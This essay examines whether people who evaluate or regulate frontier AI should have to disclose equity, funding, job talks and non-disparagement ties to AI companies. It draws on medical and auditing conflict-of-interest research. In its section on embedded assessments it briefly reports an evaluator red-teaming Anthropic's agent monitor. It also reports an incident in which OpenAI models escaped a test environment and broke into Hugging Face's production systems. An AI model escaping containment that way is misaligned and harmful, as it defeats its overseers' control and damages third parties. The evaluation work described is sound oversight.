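# Disclosure of contractual ties to AI companies by the people who evaluate or regulate frontier AI

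## Who checks frontier AI, and the case for making them declare their ties

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Outside evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities, and regulators write and enforce the rules. Many people in both groups have a tie to an AI company, such as a past job, shares, or a contract that limits what they may say about it. Disclosure means telling someone else that the tie exists. Doctors, researchers and public officials in many countries have worked under disclosure rules for decades. Such rules are recent and uneven for the people who check frontier AI, and experience in the older fields gives mixed guidance on how much they would help.

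### Evaluators and officials

An independent evaluator is an organisation or person outside an AI company that tests its models or examines its safety practices. Some are non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies. It reports no funding from the companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Other evaluators are businesses, such as the consulting firm Accenture, which became an evaluator of Anthropic's models in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

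Governments have their own evaluators. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both of which OpenAI named as collaborators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Government institutes' roles in evaluations vary a good deal. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, traced the roles of ten institutes through three joint testing exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, and no document shows it running a model. A tie to the company under test is presumably more worrying in someone who runs the tests and interprets the results than in someone who translates the questions.

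Other officials do not test models. They work for regulators, or for legislators whose bills they draft and whose questions they answer. Some of them will soon decide who may evaluate models. Under a California law passed in September 2026, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" based on their expertise, independence and methods (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). An official with shares in an AI company could then affect that company's evaluation by helping to choose the evaluator. Money also passes between the groups. METR receives funding from the UK institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

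### How an evaluation comes about

AI companies have usually agreed to be evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish evaluations that a company opts into from those that it commissions and pays for, and point out that the company controls the terms in both cases. Legislators have begun to change this, though only slightly so far. Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit from 2028, but each developer will hire its own auditor. California's law sets up a register of approved evaluators but does not require companies to use them. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

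According to OpenAI, an outside team ordinarily signs a confidentiality agreement, receives an early version of a model (sometimes one with fewer safeguards), runs its own tests, and submits anything it wants to publish for the company's approval. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and it says that payment never depends on the result. Outsiders rarely see the contracts, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

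In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access to a company's systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

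In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with company equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

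How much these outsiders can see is disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that the access in its six-week pilot is not comparable to an employee's.

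Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Anthropic pays Accenture, and said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Under the Transluce pilot, OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and may screen them for conflicts of interest. The company being tested may therefore learn about an evaluator's ties when readers of the evaluation do not.

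### Why so many of them once worked for an AI company

Much of the knowledge needed to evaluate frontier AI exists mainly inside the companies that build it. In 2025 OpenAI studied how dangerous its openly downloadable models could become if someone retrained them for harm. It asked outsiders to review its methods but not to repeat the experiments, because those required infrastructure and expertise that, by OpenAI's account, few people outside the major companies have. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has written that the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained a model, so METR has to compete with them for the same talent.

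People therefore move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate or regulate them. Barnes worked at OpenAI before starting METR. Paul Christiano led a research team at OpenAI some years before he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute in 2024. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI the same year. None of this is evidence of bias in anyone's work, but former employees can still hold shares in the company or be bound by promises to keep its information confidential or not to criticise it. Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign a non-criticism promise under threat of losing equity they had already earned.

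It also means that a strict rule would take qualified people out of a pool that is already too small, for as long as they had to wait. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly. They also want mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and waiting periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Disclosure looks attractive because it lets former employees keep working.

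### Conflict of interest as a risk

The standard account of conflict of interest comes from medical ethics. Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, set it out in a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the US Institute of Medicine adopted a similar version in a 2009 report, *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. A professional has a primary interest, which is whatever the job exists to serve, such as the patient's health or the validity of the research, and secondary interests, such as income, reputation and loyalty to friends. A conflict of interest is a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a judgement about the primary one.

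This definition requires only a risk of bias, so a doctor who owns shares in a drug company has a conflict of interest even if every prescription is impeccable. Saying so does not accuse the doctor of wrongdoing. Thompson drew the line there because outsiders can seldom tell whether money swayed a particular decision, and the person who made the decision may not know either. A rule that required proof of bias would almost never apply. Secondary interests are not shameful in themselves, since most people need an income, but they become a problem when they weigh more in a professional decision than they should.

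In the 2009 report, the severity of a conflict depends on how likely undue influence is, how much harm would follow, and whether anyone else reviews the decision. The likelihood depends on the size of the secondary interest, the closeness of the relationship and how much discretion the person has. Evaluators' discretion varies widely. Someone who runs a fixed set of questions and reports the percentage correct has little room to favour anybody. An embedded evaluator who has to decide how prominently to report an odd pattern in a company's logs has much more discretion, and may be the only outsider who sees those logs.

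Evaluators can have secondary interests other than contracts and shares. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about AI risk. Belonging to a movement can bias judgement just as money can. Thompson and the Institute of Medicine nonetheless concentrated on financial interests because an outsider can identify and measure them. Disclosure rules can concentrate on contracts for much the same reason, since a contract has a date, a text and two parties. A duty to declare one's convictions would be much harder to write, let alone enforce.

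### Disclosure and the other remedies

An engineer who left an AI company two years ago could still own shares in it, have signed a promise not to criticise it, and now work for an evaluator about to test the company's new model.

An evaluator can disclose her ties to AI companies to her employer, an ethics officer or the public, and each can respond differently. Her employer can assign her to another project. An ethics officer, whose job is to apply conflict-of-interest rules, can order a remedy while keeping the details of her finances private. The public can't do either. Readers can only adjust how much they trust her evaluation, though journalists and rival researchers may examine her work more closely. Public disclosure also leaves her with the least privacy.

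In every one of these cases the tie itself remains. The other remedies change something:

- Recusal means that she stands aside from this evaluation. She keeps her shares and can work on other companies' models, although a competitor's bad result might also raise the value of what she owns.
- Divestment means that she sells the shares or gives them up. That ends the financial interest, provided that she is able to sell, and does nothing about the promise of silence.
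- A cooling-off period fixes a time that must pass between leaving the company and evaluating it, or between evaluating it and taking a job there. Companies have their own use for such periods: Charnock and colleagues list them among the ways to protect trade secrets from embedded evaluators.
- Release from the contract removes the promise not to criticise. She cannot do this alone, because the company has to agree.

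For some ties, the proposed rule is a ban, with no option to disclose instead. Anthropic, for example, holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate. A duty to disclose has to be justified alongside such bans.

### The argument for a duty to disclose

The case for requiring evaluators and officials to declare their ties rests on six premises.

1. Ties to AI companies can bias the judgement of the people who evaluate or regulate them.
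2. People who have to declare their ties will declare them fully.
3. Readers will notice the declarations and allow for them by roughly the right amount.
4. Declaring a tie does not itself make the advice worse.
5. The duty deters people from taking on or keeping harmful ties.
6. The benefit exceeds the cost, and no better remedy makes disclosure needless.

Therefore, evaluators and officials should have to declare their ties.

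Each premise is a claim about how people behave and could be false, and some are more doubtful than they look. But the case for disclosure does not need every premise to hold, because disclosure might help in two ways. It might inform readers, which requires premises 3 and 4, or it might change which ties people have, which requires premise 5.

Suppose a tie to an AI company leads an evaluator to rate a model 10 points safer than the evidence warrants. Readers who take the rating at face value are wrong by 10 points. If the evaluator declares the tie and readers subtract 10 points, the error disappears. But if readers subtract only 3, and declaring the tie leads the evaluator to inflate the rating by another 5, readers are wrong by 12 points, which is worse than if the evaluator had not declared the tie. Readers can also discount too much. A conflict of interest is only a risk, so some evaluators'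 ratings will be unaffected by the shares they hold, and those ratings should not be discounted.

Now suppose that readers ignore declarations, so premise 3 is false, and that declaring a tie adds 2 points of inflation, so premise 4 is false too. Before the duty comes in, six evaluators with ties, each off by 10 points, produce 60 points of error. If two of them sell their shares to avoid declaring them, and lose their bias as a result, the remaining four, now off by 12 points each, produce 48. The duty then reduces error even though readers ignore the declarations. If only one sells, the other five produce 60, the same as before. The result therefore depends heavily on how strong the deterrent is, and on whether it leads experts to sell their shares or to stop evaluating.

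The argument depends more on Premise 1 than on Premise 2. If ties never bias anyone, disclosure can at most reassure the public. Thompson did recognise that purpose, but it is a weak basis for a legal duty. Premise 2 can be partly true. If most people obey the duty, readers still learn about most ties, but people who leave the form blank to hide a tie will wrongly appear to have none. A duty that people can safely ignore will also deter very little.

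The choice of audience matters most for premise 6. Divestment could make public disclosure of shareholdings pointless, since there would be none left to disclose. But someone has to know about the shares before ordering their sale, or about a promise of silence before asking the company to waive it. An objector who thinks other remedies are better therefore has a reason to doubt the value of telling the public, but that alone doesn't justify letting people hide their ties from an employer or an ethics officer.

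## Equity and other financial stakes

Shares have a clearer connection to the content of an evaluation than any other tie an evaluator or official can have to an AI company. If a report alarms investors, the owner's shares lose value. How concerning this is depends on how large the holdings are, whether the owner could have sold them, and whether sums of that size sway people's judgement.

### How people come to hold AI company equity

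AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, either shares or rights to acquire them. A stock option is a right to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. A restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met. Both usually vest, which means that employees earn them gradually. On a typical four-year American schedule, an employee who leaves after two years keeps half of the grant, known as her vested equity, and forfeits the rest. The contract may still give the company some power over vested equity, as OpenAI's threats to departing staff showed.

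Shareholders in a private company often cannot sell when they want to, because the shares have no public market and the company usually controls who may buy them. Staff mostly have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or a group of investors offers to buy shares at a set price for a limited time. OpenAI held a $1.5 billion tender offer in 2024 and a $6.6 billion one in October 2025 that valued it at $500 billion. It then bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff in a deal that valued it at $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), an August report on a Chinese financial news site. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% in ten months, which gave former employees a good reason to keep their shares.

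Some people with shares in AI companies choose to keep them. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described plans for a staff sale in February. Investors reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, but 金融界 says that staff sold less than that, perhaps because some expected a better price once Anthropic was on the stock market. Others want to sell but can't. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. Barnes wrote that she would have sold sooner, but opportunities were infrequent, and OpenAI did not let her donate the shares or give them to another employee. If a declaration states only "holds OpenAI shares", readers can't tell whether the person is keeping them in the hope of a gain or waiting for a chance to sell.

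A stock market listing makes shares much easier to sell. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 at $83 a share. The price opened at $111.50 and stood at $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). On the first day, current and former employees, consultants, officers and non-founder directors could together sell up to 315 million shares. Most of the remaining shares are under lock-up agreements, which bar the holders from selling and expire in stages over the following year. A former Anthropic employee who now works for an evaluator may therefore be able to sell some shares at once but have to wait months to sell others.

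An embedded evaluator who owns shares in the company being evaluated would do well to sell them before the evaluation begins. Once she has seen unpublished findings, selling because of them could break insider-trading law.

Listing also spreads a company's shares to people who never worked for it. Index funds and pension funds routinely buy shares in large listed companies, so an official with no other connection to Anthropic may end up with a small stake in it through a fund.

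### What a damaging report would cost its author

Suppose an evaluator holds $1,000,000 of shares in the company she is testing, and a damaging report would cut the share price by 2%. Publishing it would cost her $20,000. A colleague has $200,000 in an index fund with 5% of its money in the same company, so he has $10,000 of exposure and the same report would cost him $200.

Two evaluators could both truthfully tick a box marked "I have a financial interest in this company", even if one's interest is a hundred times the size of the other's. A declaration therefore tells readers little unless it gives at least a rough amount. The importance of that amount also depends on what else the person owns, since losing $20,000 would be a nuisance to a rich evaluator but serious for one whose savings are all in the company.

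The 2% figure is hypothetical, and nobody knows how far an evaluation could move the price. Ordinary trading can easily move it more. Anthropic's shares fell 21% from their opening price within their first three days on the market. But the evaluator can't control ordinary trading, so her incentive comes from the part of the loss she could prevent by softening a paragraph.

The index fund seems more of a concern when its owner is an official drafting a rule for the whole industry. If a quarter of the fund, or $50,000, is in AI companies and the rule would lower the value of each by 10%, the official would lose $5,000. That is still modest, but it is 25 times what the report on a single company would have cost him.

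Anthropic treats financial interest as a threat to independent judgement in its own governance. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's board, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its listing, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". The special shares that give them this power carry no economic rights.

### Does money bias judgement?

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, covered 75 papers that compared drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The review rated the quality of the evidence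 as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83), which a reader checking only the methods would have missed.

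How much of this gap is due to bias is debatable. Manufacturers may mostly sponsor trials of products they already expect to succeed, which would explain some of it. The review also covers only who paid for a study, not researchers' own shareholdings, so it is most relevant to an evaluator whose client is the company under test, such as Accenture.

An experiment can avoid the problem of companies backing winners, because the experimenter decides who has which tie. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman gave participants the same information about a company for sale and asked them to estimate its value. Some played the buyer or the seller, and others played an auditor working for one side. The auditors gave both a public valuation and a private one, and the experimenters rewarded them for accuracy in the private one. Even in private,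 when they had nothing to gain from pleasing the client, the seller's auditors valued the company higher than the buyer's auditors did. In a 2002 article in *Harvard Business Review*, Bazerman, Moore and the economist George Loewenstein put the private gap at about 30% in an early version of the study.

The same article describes a test on 139 professional auditors, who judged five ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the rest imagined working for another firm that did business with it. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with the rules.

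The experiments used hypothetical clients and small rewards, so the percentages can't be applied to someone with a million dollars in shares. But the participants seem to have believed their own slanted valuations, and that finding does carry over. Employees of AI companies who hold equity sometimes say that they never notice it affecting their decisions, and that the opinions of their friends and colleagues affect them far more. They may be right about their friends, because the experiments produced bias by giving participants little more than a role, which suggests that loyalty can distort judgement without much money. But failing to notice a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there, since the auditors presumably didn't notice theirs either.

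### Votes on new drugs

The best record of experts with real financial ties comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Before deciding on a drug, the FDA often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether the drug is safe and effective. The experts declare their interests and then vote on the record, so researchers can compare their votes with their interests.

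For *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), health policy researcher Genevieve Pham-Kanter collected 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no clear difference (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). The effect was largest among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, whose odds were 4.97 times those of members with no ties (p = 0.005).

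Odds ratios can make an effect sound larger than it is. If members without ties vote for the sponsor 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to 69%, and one of 4.97 raises it to 88%. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), a press release about the study, also lists an ownership interest only in the sponsor among the ties associated with more favourable votes.

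Companies presumably invite experts who already like their products onto their advisory boards, so the 4.97 may largely reflect opinions the experts held before they were paid. That explanation fits shares less well, because people can buy them without an invitation, though investors may also already think highly of the company.

An evaluator who owns shares in several AI companies can still have a conflict of interest. In the FDA's case, the question was usually about one product, so a member with ties to both its maker and a rival stood to gain something and lose something either way. The same would be true of an evaluator who owned shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and had to say whose model was safer. But if the finding were that no company can control its most capable models, or if the owner were an official deciding whether to regulate all the companies, every holding would give the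 owner a financial interest in the same outcome.

Other studies of the same committees found that conflicts of interest had less effect. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, yet only 1% of members' appearances ended in recusal. Votes could be analysed at 76 meetings. Excluding the votes of people with conflicts made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but did not change the outcome at any meeting.

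That is evidence against the idea that conflicted experts were deciding which drugs got approved, but it is weaker evidence that their ties had no effect on them. People with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely to vote for the drug as colleagues without one (1.03 to 1.17). For ties to the sponsor itself, the estimate was in the opposite direction, at 0.74, but it was based on 11 meetings and was compatible with anything from 0.39 to 1.39. The FDA had also excluded people with the largest stakes in advance. Its rules automatically barred anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company, which would have ruled out the evaluator with $1,000,000 of shares.

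A 2005 meeting outside the study went differently. A committee considered three painkillers, known as COX-2 inhibitors, that were suspected of causing harm. Members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

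A later analysis, *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak positive relation between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative relation under a broader definition. It also reports that traits such as a member's level of expertise explained votes better than money did. The people with the most industry ties may be the most sought-after experts, and harder to impress.

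These studies support a modest version of premise 1. Financial ties probably shift some experts' judgement, mainly when the tie is close and to a single company, but the average shift is not large. The reassuring result about outcomes applies least well to AI. The FDA's meetings had a median of nine committee members and four voting consultants, so one biased vote seldom mattered, whereas METR's first embedded assessment at Anthropic had only one evaluator, with nobody to outvote that person.

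### Spouses, pledges and shares already sold

So far the person with the stake has been the person doing the judging. Often the connection is less direct.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, began advising on safety standards for AI companies in 2023. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president and a co-founder of Anthropic and previously worked at OpenAI. Karnofsky wrote that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He regularly opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest in case anyone didn't know. He also considered limiting himself to advice without formal powers, or leaving the field altogether.

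A married couple usually shares the gains from either partner's equity, so a spouse's stake gives an evaluator much the same incentive as her own. Rules in other fields tend to treat the two alike. The FDA made committee members disclose a spouse's employment if it created a conflict. *Editorial standards and ethics*, the policy of Transformer, a publication that covers AI, bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from covering that company directly, but allows the reporter to write about its competitors if the article mentions the conflict. The policy doesn't require reporters to declare friendships, even though a close friend's fortune might well affect what they write.

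A pledge to give shares away changes who loses from a damaging report. If an evaluator with $1,000,000 in shares has made a binding promise to donate 80% of them, a report that lowers their value by 2% costs her $4,000 and the charities $16,000. Whether the pledge reduces her bias depends on how much she cares about the charities. Someone who took the job to fund malaria nets may care about the $16,000 as much as if it were her own.

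A donation match can even increase the amount at stake. According to one employee, Anthropic has matched early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. Suppose the evaluator pledges $500,000 of her shares on those terms and the match also comes in shares. Her charities are then due $2,000,000 of stock. A 2% fall in the share price costs them $40,000 and costs her $10,000 on the shares she keeps. The combined loss is $50,000, compared with $20,000 if she had made no pledge.

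An informal pledge like the one Karnofsky described is weaker than a binding one because the owner can change her mind. Barnes made a legally binding pledge in 2021 covering 80% of any OpenAI equity, which was a reasonable second best when she could not sell. Giving the shares to a charity that sells them immediately would end the financial interest, but moving them into a charitable fund that keeps them and lets the donor direct its grants would leave much of that interest in place.

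Selling the shares is cleaner still. Once Barnes had sold hers, she could no longer lose money if a bad report on OpenAI lowered the share price, though she was still bound by the non-criticism promise she had signed on leaving. Past holdings may still deserve a mention, since loyalty can outlast the shares, and the FDA asked members on its form about past as well as current interests. But a declaration that mentions past holdings should give the date of the sale, because people have less reason to sell if readers discount a former shareholder's work as heavily as a current one's.

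### A job offer

An evaluator may own no shares but hope to be given some. Suppose she is talking to the company about a job worth $500,000 more to her than her current one, and thinks she has a 20% chance of getting it. If a harsh report would cut that chance to 10%, writing it would cost her $50,000 in expectation, more than twice what it would cost the evaluator with $1,000,000 of shares.

Job talks between an evaluator and an AI company are hard to cover with a disclosure rule. No contract exists yet, the company may deny that it was serious, and the evaluator may not want her present employer to find out. The FDA's form addressed this by asking about interests under negotiation. It could not cover rewards that nobody had mentioned, and some FDA advisers received payments from drug companies only after they had voted. The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues propose would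 help, since a job that the evaluator can't take for a year or two is worth less to her today.

### A donor who owns AI company shares

An evaluator's staff can have none of these interests while a funder who does have them pays their salaries. METR is a good case to examine because it takes no money from AI companies and publishes a list of its supporters.

METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) put METR's share at about $17 million, out of roughly $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR says its other supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, The Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who followed recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

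Two of these have ties to early investors in Anthropic. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has supplied much of the money behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. When Anthropic announced its first major funding round in 2021, it said that Tallinn had led the round and Schmidt had taken part. The announcement does not show what either of them owns now.

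Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that connections like these form a general pattern, in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund the evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. The essay criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations whose AEF-1 standard has its own rule on equity. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors had paid for the groups that inspected oil companies, and doubts that routing the money through a non-profit would reassure them.

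METR's *Why donate?* says that relying on many donors keeps its evaluations independent. METR does not accept money from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Its policy was once looser; Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. As worded, the current ban does not cover outside investors, so METR could accept money from one with a billion dollars of Anthropic stock.

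Such an investor would lose $20 million if a METR report cut the price by 2%. That could affect the report only if the investor pressured METR, or if METR's staff worried about offending the investor without being asked. Either is more plausible if the investor supplies 60% of METR's budget rather than 5%. METR's public list gives no amounts and does not name every donor, so an outsider can't tell which figure is closer.

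The direction of any bias is also unclear. Tallinn has funded work on the dangers of AI for many years, and might be more pleased by an alarming report than upset by its effect on his investments. A reader who learned of his stake would not know whether to adjust METR's findings up or down. This makes disclosure less useful as a remedy, but it does not show that METR is independent.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, and replies that the criticism is about the structure and how it looks to the public. This reply partly concedes the objection, because if the donors have given up their stakes, the risk of financial bias is smaller, however the structure looks. But outsiders need some way to find out whether the donors have done so.

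Medicine has a similar gap. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examines the FDA committee members who represent patients and the public. They seldom take money from drug companies themselves, but many help run advocacy groups that do. At 38% of the 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in a group with drug company funding, and at 11% the money came from the sponsor of the drug under review. The study did not test whether these ties changed any votes. Representatives often failed to mention their groups at the meetings, and even those who did had no established way to tell the public who funded the groups.

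METR's test for conflicts of interest is whether a reasonable outsider, given full details of the potential conflicts of the staff who worked on an assessment, would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the people who pay the staff. To judge that, the outsider would need to know how much of the evaluator's budget each large donor provides and whether that donor still owns shares in the company being assessed.

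## Non-disparagement agreements

An evaluator who has sold all her shares in an AI company may still have promised never to criticise it. This promise, called a non-disparagement clause, can cover true statements. These clauses have been standard in separation agreements for years, according to Shen's *Healing the workplace means letting ex-employees tell their side of the story* (2024), a commentary by an attorney who wants companies to stop using them.

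A non-disparagement agreement can prohibit criticism that defamation law and confidentiality agreements allow. Defamation law applies even without a contract and concerns false statements that damage a reputation. A confidentiality agreement covers specified information, whether it makes the company look good or bad. Suppose a former engineer who signed both kinds of agreement writes that the safety policy on the company's website is inadequate. She has revealed no secret and stated nothing false, but she may have broken her promise not to disparage the company. If she instead leaks an impressive unpublished test result, she breaks only her promise of confidentiality.

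Companies have a reason to want non-disparagement clauses, because someone who has just lost a job may tell a one-sided story about it, and the employer often can't reply without discussing private matters in public. So the employer offers severance pay in exchange for silence, and the employee can turn the money down. That would justify a narrow promise not to complain about the dismissal, but not the lifelong ban on criticising the company's products that OpenAI asked for.

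### OpenAI's exit agreement

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign such promises since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong that quotes the main terms:

- Employees agreed not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation".
- They agreed not to interfere with its relationships with staff, founders, suppliers or investors.
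- They agreed to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever".
- If they broke these promises, they would be liable for any damages OpenAI suffered, with no upper limit.

Severance deals ordinarily offer new money, but OpenAI offered departing employees the vested equity they had already earned. From 2019, OpenAI warned in its exit papers that anyone who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose that equity, and in at least two cases it gave people only seven days to decide. When one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat, telling him he could keep his shares but could not sell them in future tender offers.

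The threat to cancel shares gave a former employee far more to lose than owning the shares alone would. The evaluator who would lose $20,000 on her $1,000,000 of shares by publishing a damaging report would expect to lose another $50,000 if she thought there was a 5% chance the company would respond by cancelling them all. The expected loss from cancellation depends on how angry the company is, so she has a reason to soften even a report that investors would ignore.

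Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. This put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The agreement became public on 17 May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described it in Vox. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that it barred former staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

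OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the exit papers had contained a provision on cancelling equity, and wrote that he had not known about it. This became harder to believe a few days later, when documents came out showing that in April 2023 he had signed incorporation papers giving the holding company broad powers to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

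### The release and its limits

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of them from their non-disparagement promises and would not cancel vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. OpenAI also said it would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. The one exception it stated, as quoted by Quartz, was where "the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

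In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI could not simply cancel such an agreement, since the former employee might want the company to stay bound by its promise. Piper wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, had a mutual agreement, and that the OpenAI staff who went on to lead Anthropic probably did too. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, made the same guess about Anthropic's founders. Neither offered documents. A mutual promise would be at least as much of a problem as a one-sided one for someone who evaluates OpenAI, because breaking it could free the company to criticise her in return.

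The emails also left recipients unsure of their position. Barnes wrote that OpenAI had told her informally that it would release her from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions, but not from the whole agreement. The agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties, and she didn't know whether an email counted. OpenAI told other recipients only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, an intention it could later change.

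One former OpenAI employee wanted to announce that he had been released from his non-disparagement agreement, but noticed that he was still bound by a promise not to mention the agreement. He wrote to OpenAI's human resources department and got permission, and he wondered how many others had not thought to ask.

### Anthropic's clauses and current policies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote in mid-2024 that the company had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. Anthropic had started removing them that June. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce it against people who raised safety concerns.

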